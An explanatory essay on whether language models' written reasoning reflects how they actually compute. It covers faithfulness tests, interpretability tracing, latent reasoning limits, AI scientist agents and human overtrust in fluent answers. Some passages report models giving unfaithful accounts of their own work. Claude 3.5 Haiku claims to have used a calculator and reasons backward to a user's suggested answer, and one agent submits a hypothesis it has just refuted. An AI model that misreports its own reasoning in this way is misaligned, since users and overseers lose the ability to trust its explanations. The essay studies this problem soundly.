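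One question asked what percentage of a fictional people, the Huhulians, own at least four TVs, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. On this question, the model's answer evidently depended on its written reasoning.

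In a second test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. The last two columns of the table range from 0 (the change never altered the answer) to 1 (it always did). The model had 175 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
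|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The written reasoning mattered most in algebra, where the model did badly without it, and hardly at all in easy science, where the model could already answer the questions. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the model's answers but barely improved their accuracy.

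Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models' answers depended less on the written reasoning on most tasks, and described that reasoning as less faithful. That description is too strong, because a large model may be able to solve an easy problem without writing anything and still describe its method correctly. The researchers note that reasoning written after the fact can be faithful. Adding mistakes to the reasoning can also mislead, because a model that corrects the planted mistake keeps the same answer, and the test then counts its reasoning as unused. This would matter more for reasoning models, which often recheck their steps.

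In two further tests, rewording the text made little difference, which is evidence against a hidden code in the choice of words, and replacing it with rows of dots removed the benefit, so having more text to process before answering was not enough on its own. *RFEval* (2026) updates this approach for reasoning models. It inserts an argument for a different conclusion and requires both that the output is consistent from start to finish and that the inserted argument influences it.

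### Tracing the computation

Changing the written reasoning can show that an answer depends on it. To learn what happens between the question and the first written word, researchers have to look inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They trained a substitute for parts of its network that is easier to interpret. Its units, called features, often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features activated which others, then tested their findings by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

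When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model immediately answered Austin. In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. It had therefore taken an intermediate step that it never wrote down. The trace also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step route.

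A medical example comes closer to causal reasoning. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and had the model choose one other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The prompt didn't name preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features representing it were active and led to the suggestion. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits the gallbladder disorders that other features represented. The answer therefore depended on a diagnosis, at least in this textbook case.

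In mental arithmetic, the model's explanation did not match its computation. To add 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the standard method: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add through a separate process, the adjustment of its weights.

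Other networks also add in ways unlike the method taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating the helix. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a module in Llama 3.1 8B that adds using circular representations. A model's unfaithful explanation of how it added is therefore weak evidence that it did no calculation.

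The researchers also found that the model's written steps related to its computation in three ways. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model worked out the root of 64 and wrote what it had done. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator and apparently guessed. In the third case, the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said the final answer was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and reported a cosine of 0.8. (In radians, the true value is about 0.76.) When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one, but it found the correct square root whatever the user suggested.

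These examples show that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. The method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation.

A quicker technique reads words directly from a network's internal activity. *MicroLens* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on a question whose answer was Canberra. "Canberra" was already the top-ranked word at the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning or mentioned Australia. This suggests that the model already had the answer, but doesn't prove that it used that early answer.

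*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) examines small models that carry out intermediate steps as internal states instead of words. Earlier researchers had found patterns in these states that looked like a search or a calculation. The same patterns also appeared in comparison models that lacked the supposed mechanism, so the patterns alone don't show that a model uses it. Removing the intermediate states from one model left its accuracy at 98% on a task about following links but reduced its accuracy on arithmetic from 36% to 8%. A model can evidently need its intermediate steps for one kind of problem but not for another.

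### How far models get without writing

Many benchmark questions require little or no written reasoning. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), models that could write no more than 32 tokens scored 68% to 95% on two popular sets of exam and science questions. Causal calculation seems to benefit more from written reasoning. GPT-5.5's score on CLadder rose from 81% to 95% with reasoning.

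Questions that chain facts together can test how much a model can work out without writing out its reasoning. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" requires two steps, recalling that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports how often models answered such questions correctly when they had to reply immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

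A model may sometimes have read the two facts together, so it doesn't need to combine them. To rule this out, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The study used models that are now old, including GPT-4o, but its result still suggests that success with familiar facts overstates what a model could do with the unfamiliar causal links in a new problem.

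*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses a task that requires no remembered facts. An object has 60 possible orientations, each with a name. The prompt gives the starting orientation, a sequence of rotations, and a list of what each rotation does to each orientation, and the model must name the final orientation. Each state depends on the one before, as in a causal chain, so the model can't skip ahead. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, using its full written reasoning, was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. When the researchers prevented the models from reasoning in writing, or let them finish and then replaced the text with filler of the same length, no model got more than 3% right, compared with the 1.7% expected from guessing.

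This is strong evidence that the models needed the content of the written steps, even for a chain of four links. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones might manage longer chains without writing out the steps.

Even with written reasoning, accuracy on such tasks falls as the chain gets longer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a well-known paper from Apple, reported a similar finding. The researchers gave models puzzles, such as moving a tower of disks, and increased the size step by step. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary models on the smallest puzzles and clearly better on medium ones, but both failed completely on large ones. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply mostly written by Claude Opus, objected that some of the puzzles had no solution and that the tests did not separate reasoning from the ability to produce very long outputs. Moving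 a tower of 15 disks, for example, takes 32,767 moves.

Stronger reasoning models have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). The 2025 models' failures on large puzzles therefore did not come from a general inability to solve hard problems. Researchers still disagree about how the written steps contribute to such results.

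### Training on the wrong steps

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on irrelevant steps did not remove the benefit of written steps, although it should have if the steps help because they spell out a valid method. The researchers used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid because a program can check every step of a solution. A standard search algorithm called A* solved each maze and printed each cell it considered, with the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance remaining. The researchers then trained small networks from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each followed by the search record and the correct path.

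A second set of networks learned from shuffled records, in which each maze came with the search record of a different maze but the path at the end was still correct. A third network learned from mazes and paths alone.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Paths only | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same type | 10% | 80% | 83% |
| Without loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0% | 12% |
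| With loops | Same type | not given | 56% | 89% |
| With loops | Caves | not given | 62% | 95% |

The networks trained on swapped records found at least as many valid paths as those trained on correct ones, even though every search record they wrote before a valid path was invalid. Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the search records valid. It raised the accuracy of one network trained on correct records from 56% to 89%, but the share of its valid paths that followed a valid search record fell from 81% to 43%. The reward depended only on the path, so the network was not rewarded for keeping its search records valid.

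The accuracy figures don't explain why irrelevant records help. They may give the network extra steps of computation before it answers, or they may only make its training more effective. Removing the records from a trained network would help distinguish these explanations.

The result may not apply to large models. The networks had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 symbols, and they were not trained on English. To them, the word for opening a new cell had no meaning beyond its place in these records, while a large model has been trained on many arguments in which the steps do lead to the conclusion. With half a million examples of one type of puzzle, a network can also develop its own way of solving it, but a user's causal question may be unlike anything in a large model's training. Finally, a single wrong step invalidates a whole record, so the falling rate after reinforcement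 learning doesn't mean that most of the steps were wrong.

Valmeekam and colleagues also report largely similar results from further training Qwen3 8B, which does know English, and this weakens the second reservation. But they acknowledge that the long, ambiguous reasoning of large models is nearly impossible to check in the same way. The maze result shows that better answers after written steps don't prove that the steps describe a valid method. It doesn't show that written reasoning is generally irrelevant, since the content of the steps did matter in the rotation task and the Huhulian question.

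Sometimes only part of the text is essential, too. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) trained models on tasks such as multiplying large numbers and kept only the numbers and symbols in the written steps. Performance hardly changed, which suggests that the text mainly stored intermediate results. *State over Tokens* (2025) develops this into a general account. A network starts afresh each time it produces a token, so anything it needs to carry forward has to be in the text. The text can carry that information without being a correct explanation in English.

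For the first hospital, a model could write that 0.25 of all patients are severe cases who would recover with treatment and 0.45 are mild cases who would, then add these to get 0.70. If changing 0.45 to 0.35 in its text lowered the answer to 0.60, that would show that the model uses the number, but not why it weighted each group by one half. The model might write that severity confounds the comparison when it actually adjusts every table that comes in two parts. Only testing it on the hospital where severity comes after treatment would reveal this habit.

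## Scientific investigations run by AI agents

An agent that runs a whole investigation has to choose experiments, interpret the results and revise its beliefs, often over dozens of steps and without being asked to state probabilities. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how agents do this in chemistry, physics and materials science. They conclude that agents can carry out scientific work but don't reason in the way that makes science self-correcting.

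The Corral benchmark covers eight domains. In four of them, the agent mostly has to carry out a known procedure: simulating molecules, modelling catalyst surfaces, training a program to predict the properties of materials, or operating a real atomic force microscope. In a fifth, it has to search through many possible routes for synthesising a molecule. In the other three, it has to use hypotheses to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, find the layout of a hidden electrical circuit, or identify the ions in a solution.

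The researchers ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in total. They used two scaffolds. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its tool calls as a single stream of text. In the other, it calls tools through a structured interface.

### From a test tube to a graph

In the ion task, the agent receives a simulated sample and has to name the metal ions in it. It can add reagents, measure acidity, filter out solids and hold a little of the sample in a flame. A program calculates the result of each step from thermodynamic data. The sample is small, so wasted tests leave less for useful ones. The easiest version has three to five candidate ions, and the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react alike. With ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the right ions in 60% of runs on the easiest version and 28% on the hardest. GPT-4o did so in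 6% and 0% of runs, respectively.

Suppose adding chloride produces a white solid. Silver and lead both form one, but ammonia dissolves the silver compound and not the lead compound. A careful agent would consider both metals, then add ammonia to rule one out.

To see whether agents work like this, the researchers turned traces into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace 20 messages at a time and labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and commitments to an answer. It then linked them with arrows, for example from a hypothesis to its test, from the test to its result, and from an old hypothesis to a revised one. If an agent guessed silver, saw that the solid didn't dissolve in the ammonia and switched to lead, the graph would show a revision after a refutation. If the agent never mentioned the solid again, that evidence would have no outgoing arrow, and the trace would count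 as one in which the agent ignored evidence.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Left a hypothesis untested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revised a hypothesis after a refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Ran several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

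In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" but submitted that ester anyway, reasoning that simulations can contain errors. In another run, it retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed at structures without using the list.

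### What counts as ignoring evidence

The 68% figure sounds worse than it is, because a single unused result puts a trace in this category. An agent that collects 22 results and uses each with 95% probability will leave at least one unused in about 68% of its runs, since 1 − 0.95²² ≈ 0.68. Agents in Corral averaged 15 to 39 messages per run, depending on the domain, usually with a tool call in each. They could therefore reach the reported rate while using nearly all their evidence.

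The labelling rules also count some evidence as ignored when the agent may have used it. They treat every tool output as evidence, even a message confirming that a file has been saved. They don't allow an arrow directly from evidence to a test, so a result that prompts the next experiment without a written judgment in between is counted as ignored. Models can also use information without writing it down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Texas as the step between Dallas and Austin. The rate of ignored evidence was highest, at 82%, in routine workflows, where agents follow a known procedure and much of the tool output needs no response. It was 60% in domains that depend on hypotheses.

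Three experts checked the labels on 25 traces and agreed with Claude 95.7% of the time, which suggests that the labels and arrows Claude supplied are mostly reliable. But ignored evidence shows up as a missing arrow, which is harder to notice, and the researchers had told Claude to leave out any arrow it was unsure of.

The revision figures have a different problem, which is that the graphs record when an agent changes its hypothesis but not the degrees of belief that Bayes' rule updates. If an agent guesses silver and the solid then dissolves in ammonia, it should keep its hypothesis and become more confident, yet its trace would count among the 71% without a revision. The low rate of independent tests is harder to explain this way, although one decisive test can be enough.

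Ríos-García and colleagues write that agents do not adapt their reasoning to the task as a human practitioner would, but they did not test any human scientists. People may also do badly on the same criteria, as most of Wason's participants did at first.

The study also did not test whether runs with these patterns fail more often, which matters for deciding whether to trust an agent. Comparing the three models gives mixed hints. Claude scored best overall and was the most likely to revise a hypothesis after a refutation and to test one in several ways. But it also ignored evidence most often, while GPT-OSS-120B, which scored worst with ReAct, ignored it least.

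The figures for GPT-OSS-120B deserve little weight. The graphs cover only ReAct runs, because these contain explicit reasoning, and this model seems to have had trouble with the ReAct format. An agent whose tool calls fail cannot test its hypotheses, however well it reasons. The model scored 0% with ReAct and 100% with the structured interface on catalyst surfaces, and 5% and 78% respectively on the easiest synthesis problems.

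The exact rates are also in some doubt. They come from a sample of 626 traces, and one passage in the paper's appendix gives the rate of revision after refutation as 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, while a table in the same appendix gives 41% and 21%. The individual failures are real, and agents that revise so rarely in hypothesis-driven work probably miss things. However, the study doesn't establish how often agents reason badly, or that they do so more often than people do.

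It also provides little evidence about the best agents of late 2026, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models have overtaken all three. In ACED, GPT-6 Astra repaired about half of the systems by running experiments whose results it could not have predicted from prior knowledge.

### Starting from another agent's steps

Ríos-García and colleagues then started agents partway through a task. They ran each task 15 times and chose those that the agents sometimes solved and sometimes failed. New runs began with steps copied from an earlier run, including its reasoning. The program repeated the earlier tool calls so that the test tubes or files were in the right state. Some agents received only the first one or two steps, and others received all but the last one or two.

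Giving agents one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise their success rate when the task was to train a program to predict material properties. On tasks involving ions, spectra or synthesis, agents improved only when given nearly the whole successful run. Giving them nearly all of a failed run reduced success rates to 12% or less on the ion and spectra tasks, while the rate on the material-properties task stayed at 40% or above.

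The researchers take this as further evidence that the problem lies in the model, since even extreme help at the start did not fix it. But the first steps of an ion analysis, such as listing the available reagents, may be steps any agent would take anyway, and copying them would then help little.

The failed runs are more informative, because an agent that could spot a mistake in its inherited reasoning should sometimes have recovered, and these agents rarely did. In the ion task, this may be partly because the earlier steps had used up the sample. That matters less for spectra, since the agent can usually request another spectrum.

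The paper's abstract goes further, stating that the patterns of poor reasoning persist even when agents receive nearly complete successful runs. But the results of this experiment are success rates, not counts of these patterns, so they do not show whether the agents' reasoning changed.

For ions and spectra, the chance that an agent succeeded on every attempt fell below 5% after four to six attempts. Coin tosses would give about the same result, since the chance of five heads in a row is 3%. This shows that the agents were unreliable, as their success rates had already shown.

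### Making agents record their beliefs

A scaffold could require agents that leave hypotheses untested to keep track of them, but Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that this would help. In their statistical model, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. However, they compared only two simple scaffolds, and neither required the agent to keep a list of hypotheses.

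Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a scaffold that records how an AI agent tests and revises its hypotheses. Under their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent enters each hypothesis in a registry with a testable prediction and a probability. After a test, it attaches the result, states whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis, and gives a new probability with its reasons. The program accepts a change of probability only if the agent certifies that the test was sound. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported once its probability reaches 0.8 and as refuted once it falls to 0.2. It can also shelve a hypothesis if it explains why. Nobody can delete an entry, so a reader can trace what happened to every hypothesis after it was proposed.

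In tests of the protocol, GPT-5.5 investigated three questions about crystals. For each, the agent had to determine which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces favours in a family of compounds, and explain the pattern. In one family, the agent gave a textbook mechanism a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after running tests. It gave a refined version of the mechanism a probability of 0.58, which fell to 0.18. The probability of another idea rose from 0.45 to 0.83, and that idea became part of the final rule.

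An ordinary planning agent with the same model and tools spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates. This comparison, with three runs of each agent, shows that GPT-5.5 will record its beliefs when a protocol requires it. It does not show that the protocol leads to better conclusions, because the planning agent may have revised its beliefs without stating a probability, and the researchers did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' answers.

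The agent also decides for itself whether a test was sound and how far to move its probability, and no formula links the two. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up refuted. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have been right about these hypotheses or may not have tested them hard enough. They propose independent auditors as a next step.

The registry would give such an auditor something definite to check. In one entry, one result lowered a probability from 0.35 to 0.16. By Bayes' rule, this is correct only if the result was about 2.8 times as likely with the hypothesis false as with it true. An auditor can ask whether that ratio is right, which is hard to do with ordinary written reasoning. The entry could still fail to reflect what influenced the agent, for the same reasons that written reasoning can be unfaithful.

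The benefits also depended on the model. GPT-5.5 proposed 14.7 hypotheses per run on average and either reached a verdict on each or set it aside. GPT-4.1 proposed four. In one run it proposed three, ran calculations and never attached the results to any of them.

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a scaffold can improve results. Its agent keeps several structural causal models as rival explanations. It looks for the intervention on which the models' predictions differ most, and records each prediction before running the experiment. It then revises the models that were wrong, and rejects any revision that contradicts earlier results.

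On DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark in which agents have to find physical laws that differ from the real ones, EvoSCM raised GPT-5.5's success rate on a single attempt from 7% to 56% and GPT-5.4's from 2% to 38%. Four other methods for improving agents left GPT-5.5 at 11% or below. GPT-5.5 ran fewer experiments with EvoSCM (1,685) than without it (2,206), so the gain did not come from running more experiments.

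Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only 11 problems, with five attempts at each. Some of the gain could also come from fitting equations to data rather than comparing hypotheses. Even so, the improvement is far too large to fit the view that scaffolds hardly matter. It also supports part of Ríos-García and colleagues' argument, since an agent made to follow something like the scientific method found more of the right laws.

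### When the process matters

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that an agent's results are only as trustworthy as the process that produced them. If an agent reaches the right answer while ignoring contrary evidence, nobody knows whether it will be right next time. They conclude that such a process cannot justify its results.

One reply is that experiments can track causes even if language models cannot. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of the experiments that followed, regardless of how he thought of it.

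The clearest case is in mathematics. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The conjecture implies that quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. The company's research system, which used a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof has a certificate from Lean and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

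Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. If a proof passes, the theorem holds, whether an AI system found the proof by careful reasoning or by discarding many bad ideas. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the conjecture they meant, but they can do that without the system's reasoning trace.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and some kinds of programming, where a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost. In those fields, a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep those that pass. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result answers only part of the question.

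When a test is imperfect, how much a confirmed hypothesis can be trusted depends partly on how the agent chose its hypotheses. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 hypotheses about genes, of which 10 are true. A laboratory test detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. It will confirm 8 true hypotheses and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of those confirmed are true. If a more careful agent proposes 1,000 hypotheses of which 300 are true, the same test will confirm 240 true ones and 35 false ones, so 87% of those confirmed are true. A positive result looks the same in both cases but deserves much more trust in the second. Proof checkers are meant never to confirm a false claim, and with a test like that, all the confirmed hypotheses would be true for both agents.

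Further tests can make up for a careless process. If the laboratory independently retests the first agent's confirmed hypotheses, about 72% of those that pass again will be true. So the disagreement is partly about how many tests a laboratory can run. With enough good tests, it can ignore how the agent found its hypotheses, but few laboratories can repeat every experiment several times.

An experiment may also confirm the outcome an agent predicted without testing the agent's explanation. For example, it can show that switching off a gene slows the growth of one strain of yeast without showing that the agent is right about why. Anyone who applies the explanation to another strain, or to a patient, is relying on something the experiment did not check. In ACED, agents often found a working repair without explaining the cause correctly.

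### Discoveries in the laboratory

Agents have also made empirical discoveries. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies brewer's yeast. The system is an updated version of Eve, a robot originally designed for drug discovery, with language models and automated reasoning added. It can identify a biological question, recommend experiments and evaluate their results, and it has made new discoveries with little human intervention.

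The evidence for the discoveries comes from yeast cells rather than from fluent text, so a plausible but wrong hypothesis could have failed. But the whole system made them, and its automated reasoning may supply some of the discipline that Ríos-García and colleagues found missing in language models. The discoveries therefore do not show that a language model would have tested its ideas properly by itself.

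Zitnik writes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". Individual successes prove that such systems can make discoveries, but both agents in the calculation above could announce some true discoveries. To estimate how far to trust a system's next hypothesis, readers also need to know how many of its earlier ones failed, and researchers seldom announce failures.

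In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, a Japanese article on the announcement, notes an objection to calling AI the discoverer, which is that new knowledge comes from people working together with a growing set of tools. The objection is about credit, but it also bears on trust. Ríos-García and colleagues point out that human scientists, unlike agents, work under peer review and replication. But other scientists can review and repeat an agent's experiment just as they would a colleague's. A careless agent is less dangerous in a field that routinely makes these checks than in a company that acts on the agent's report the same day.

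### Choosing what to investigate

Someone has to decide which questions are worth the effort of testing, and no proof checker or laboratory can show this in advance. Models may be worse at choosing questions than at writing proofs, because developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. This is likely to be true of research for as long as people have to choose the projects.

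*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one open-ended skill, judging research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt strongly confident. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing correctly in 60% of pairs. Most other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest agents at the time. The estimate for human researchers was 77%.

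Newer models have not closed the gap. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that Astra did worse than guessing, while two other new models scored near chance. General progress in models evidently does not automatically improve scores on this test. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

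Some of the low scores may come from how models read the task. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5 got 69% right. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is well below chance. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A model that consistently prefers the proposal that answers the question more closely over the more valuable one would score below 50%.

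The standard is also open to question. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had little room to think and no web search. More importantly, nobody carried out the proposed projects. A low score shows that a model disagrees with experienced researchers, who also disagree with one another on about a quarter of the pairs. To find out whose judgment is better, someone would have to fund both the projects the models prefer and those the researchers prefer, then compare the results.

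## How people judge reasoning ability from fluent text

A laboratory can test a hypothesis an agent proposes, and the proof assistant Lean can check a proof it writes. But most people who ask a language model a question see only the answer, so they have to judge from the text whether the model worked it out.

### Why a good explanation is convincing

If a job applicant explains clearly why severity confounds the comparison in the first hospital, the interviewer will probably, and sensibly, conclude that the applicant understands confounding. Suppose 80% of applicants who understand it can give such an explanation, compared with 10% of those who don't. If the interviewer initially thought there was a 50% chance that the applicant understood, Bayes' rule raises this to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%.

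A language model's training text contains many explanations of confounding, so the model might write a good one 99% of the time if it can handle a new hospital correctly, and 95% of the time if it can't. The same explanation then raises the probability that the model can handle the hospital correctly from 50% to only 51%. A reader who applies the interviewer's figures to the model would still raise that probability to 89%.

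Readers also respond to how easy a text is to read, which psychologists call processing fluency. In a 1999 experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, people were more likely to judge statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when the colour of the print made them easy to read. Quattrociocchi and colleagues note that fluency is normally a useful cue, because it tends to go with familiarity, honesty and skill at communicating. Confidence is a similar cue. They cite a mock trial in which jurors found confident witnesses more credible and expert, and a later study in which people learned to discount misplaced confidence only with experience.

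Fluency can also make readers overestimate how well they understand something. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites Koriat and Bjork's 2005 finding that people become overconfident when material feels fluent. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant, fluent AI answers weaken the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check.

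*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum, 2023) explains why fluency fails as a cue to reasoning ability in language models. It distinguishes formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to understand and use language in the world. The two rely on different mechanisms in the human brain. *Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of people with aphasia, a language disorder, who may have trouble forming sentences but can still solve logic puzzles or compose music.

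Language models in 2023 already wrote fluently, but they performed unevenly on tasks that require reasoning. Their reasoning has improved greatly since then. Because they were fluent before that improvement, fluency does not reveal which models have improved or on which problems.

### What users think a model knows

Overtrust means trusting a system's answers more than their accuracy warrants. To measure it, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities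 it assigned to possible answers. Chatbot users normally don't see these probabilities.

Participants were much worse calibrated than the models. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so someone who is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time is off by 30 percentage points. For GPT-3.5's answers, participants were off by about 29 points on average, mostly because they were too confident.

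The choice of questions probably exaggerates this figure. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly. A participant who expected a model's usual performance would have looked overconfident.

A second measure, less open to this objection, is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This happened about 75% to 78% of the time with the models' own confidence, but only 59% to 60% of the time with participants' confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The models' confidence therefore contained information about likely errors that their explanations did not convey.

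In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They were more confident in the right answer than the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation.

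Participants responded sensibly to "I am not sure" and "I am somewhat sure". When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, both measures improved. But participants' answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone find a better one. When participants rejected a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

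A model can also decline to answer when it doesn't know, and current models differ greatly in how often they do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses when it cannot answer a question correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

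How often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer affects how far a user should trust it. Suppose one model knows the answers to 80% of a user's questions and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest. About 13% of the answers it gives will be wrong. If another model knows only 60% but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, about 3% of its answers will be wrong. The second model's answers deserve more trust even though it knows less, and a user can't tell this from how well either model writes.

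### From one answer to the next

People also have to predict how a model will do on questions they haven't asked yet. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these predictions using questions from 79 tasks in two popular benchmarks. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements.

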